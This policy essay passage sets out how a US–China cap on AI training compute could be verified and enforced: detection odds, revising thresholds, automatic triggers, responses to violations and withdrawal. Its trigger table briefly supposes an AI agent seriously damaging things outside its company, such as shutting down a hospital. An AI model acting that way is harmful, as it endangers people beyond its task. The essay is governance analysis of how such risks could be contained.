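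An AI standard could require a 90% chance of finding an undeclared cluster of 15,000 H100-equivalents within 165 days of its first use. The table shows how the demand on monitors changes with the required probability.

| Chance of detection within 165 days | Chance needed each month |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 57% |

Raising certainty from 90% to 99% would take much more access and so expose more secrets. Whether the extra certainty is worth it depends on how bad a single successful breach would be, and two governments may well disagree. The standard should also specify what monitors might miss while meeting it, such as a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach the cap.

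Fixing the numerical standards for verification early makes it harder for opponents to demand stricter ones whenever a deal comes close. The agreement could allow a change only when someone demonstrates, in a joint trial, a way of cheating that lowers detection below the agreed rate. Each government would still judge compliance for itself. DeSutter argued that international organisations should have no say in such judgments, and the MIRI draft would give both governments all the technical body's data so that each could do its own analysis.

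### Setting and revising the threshold

Monitoring would help negotiators choose the cap. Each declaration gives the number of operations used to train a model, and joint tests measure the model's abilities. Suppose the two governments decide that no model should pass a certain score on tests of automated AI research. Suppose also that, in 18 months of reports, five models have reached that score, and the most efficient used 8 × 10^25 operations, including all training after the main run. A cap of 10^26 would be too high because it would allow that model.

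The negotiators would start from the lowest figure and allow for efficiency gains before the next review. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the review is six months away, they would divide by about 2.4, which gives 3.3 × 10^25. Halving that as a safety margin gives a cap of about 1.6 × 10^25.

Without such records, negotiators have to guess where to set a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. Several strong models were already a little above that limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations.

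To keep a threshold within a factor of two of the right level, the parties would have to revise it every seven to eight months if efficiency improves threefold a year, every four to five months at sixfold, and every three to four months at tenfold. The MIRI draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be far too infrequent, though its technical body could test declared models and adjust definitions between conferences.

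If both governments must agree to change a cap, neither can loosen it alone, but either can block a reduction. If the cap instead fell automatically, by about 14% a month at the sixfold rate, a government that wanted to stop the fall would have to persuade the other. The governments could use joint tests to correct the rate twice a year.

Even a falling cap works only for a few years. After three years at that rate, a cap of 10^26 would have fallen to about 4.6 × 10^23, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 13 days. Outsiders might never find a cluster that small, so the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Commenters on the *AI 2040* announcement objected that Plan A would not do enough to limit such research, and one wanted penalties for sharing new AI knowledge. A reply on behalf of the plan cited its existing measures against algorithmic progress. Research restrictions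 are much harder to verify than chip counts, and they limit what scientists may say to each other, so a compute cap is most useful in its early years.

### Events that could trigger a limit

Governments that aren't ready for a cap could agree now on the events that would start one. In a crisis they would have little time to negotiate, and the country that had suffered less harm might see an advantage in delay.

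The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies this as a gap in Plan A. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while in use, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which relies on radar that gives a clear signal of an attack. The signal of danger from AI might be a panel of experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present and invited better proposals.

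The triggers in the table are examples. Each has a measure, someone who can confirm it, and a consequence that does not need a new negotiation.

| Event | Who confirms it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of model improvement at a leading company for two quarters running | Evaluators approved by both sides | Cap on compute for automated AI research |
| A model passes an agreed danger score | Joint tests | No larger training run in either country for 90 days |
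| An AI agent does serious damage outside its company, such as shutting down a hospital | The victim's government, through the incident channel | Company suspends the model; joint inquiry |
| Inspectors find an undeclared cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents | Inspectors from both sides | Extra inspections, and a search for connected sites |

The research trigger matters most and is the hardest to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was close to a doubling but very uncertain. A rule based on the best estimate would have left Washington and Beijing arguing about the method, and a rule that required certainty would not have taken effect. Requiring the same result in two consecutive quarters reduces the effect of chance but delays the trigger by three months.

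A limit that starts automatically should also have an end date, or governments will fear being trapped in it. It could lapse after 90 days unless both governments renew it. A government might then wait for it to expire, but inspectors would have used the 90 days to learn whether the companies had stopped.

### Ambiguous evidence and violations

Most alarms will be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a site is hiding a forbidden run, and that a power sensor raises an alarm at 80% of sites hiding a run and 5% of honest sites. After one alarm, the chance that the site is cheating is about 46%, which justifies a visit but not a penalty. If a second, independent instrument with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 93%.

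| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Late or inconsistent report | Written explanation within five days; more frequent reports after repeated errors |
| Unexplained chips or computing at a declared site | Inspectors seal the disputed chips until the operator accounts for them |
| Good evidence of an undeclared site | Short-notice visit that the host cannot refuse |
| Refused access | Suspension of chip sales or other market access |
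| Confirmed run above the cap | The developer stops, inspectors lock the partly trained model, and the country gives up the chips involved |

Daley suggests stronger inspection and the suspension of market access as graduated consequences, and the MIRI draft adds sanctions and the surrender of hardware. Small, reliably imposed penalties suit ambiguous cases because a government can reverse them if the suspicion proves wrong.

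A weakness of the MIRI draft is that its council, at first only the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so a suspected country could veto its own inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it. Two countries could instead allow each other a set number of inspections each year without needing approval. Experience with other treaties supports such a rule. Wan and colleagues credit the Open Skies Treaty's good score to its automatic triggers and depth of access.

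The MIRI draft allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, if lesser measures fail. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement set rules for the use of force. They cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a similar strike by the United States or China on the other could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat won't deter either country if neither believes it would be carried out.

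Plan A relies on a different threat, in which each country could destroy the other's AI computing but would lose its own as a result. One risk, raised in the critical essay on the plan, is that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might use this power in an unrelated dispute. A first cap should instead rely on penalties that governments have used before, such as trade restrictions.

Withdrawal needs its own rule because it is the fastest route to a breakout. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. They admit such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Beijing is unlikely to accept these, having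 objected to alleged kill switches in Nvidia's chips. A more modest rule would keep inspectors and network records in place throughout the notice period, so the remaining country would know whether it had to respond.

### How the transition could fail

Even with an up-to-date threshold, AI development in a third country could undermine a cap between two others. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A country with 50,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days, and an American or Chinese company could rent those chips. While the two governments still control most of the supply, they can reduce this risk by allowing advanced chip sales only to countries that accept the same declarations and inspections. They would have to start before the cap, because they have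 much less bargaining power over countries that already have the chips.

Inspectors may also find a breach after the model has been trained. A developer can copy a finished model onto a few disks in minutes, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. The agreement could still deny the violator some benefits, for example by checking that no declared site runs the forbidden model. Letting the other side train an equally large model would restore the balance but abandon the cap. Checks during the training run work better. Developers at declared sites could deposit a commitment to the partly trained model every few days, so that inspectors could compare the work done so far with the declared total.

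A government could also monitor for years without ever accepting a limit. Friedman thinks Washington would reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved the American lead as containment. Better verification would not settle that dispute. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

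The two governments could set a date, such as two years after the first declarations, by which each must say publicly whether it accepts a cap at the level its inspectors can verify. Either could still refuse, but it would be refusing a specific cap with a measured chance of detecting violations, so it could no longer give the lack of verification as its reason.
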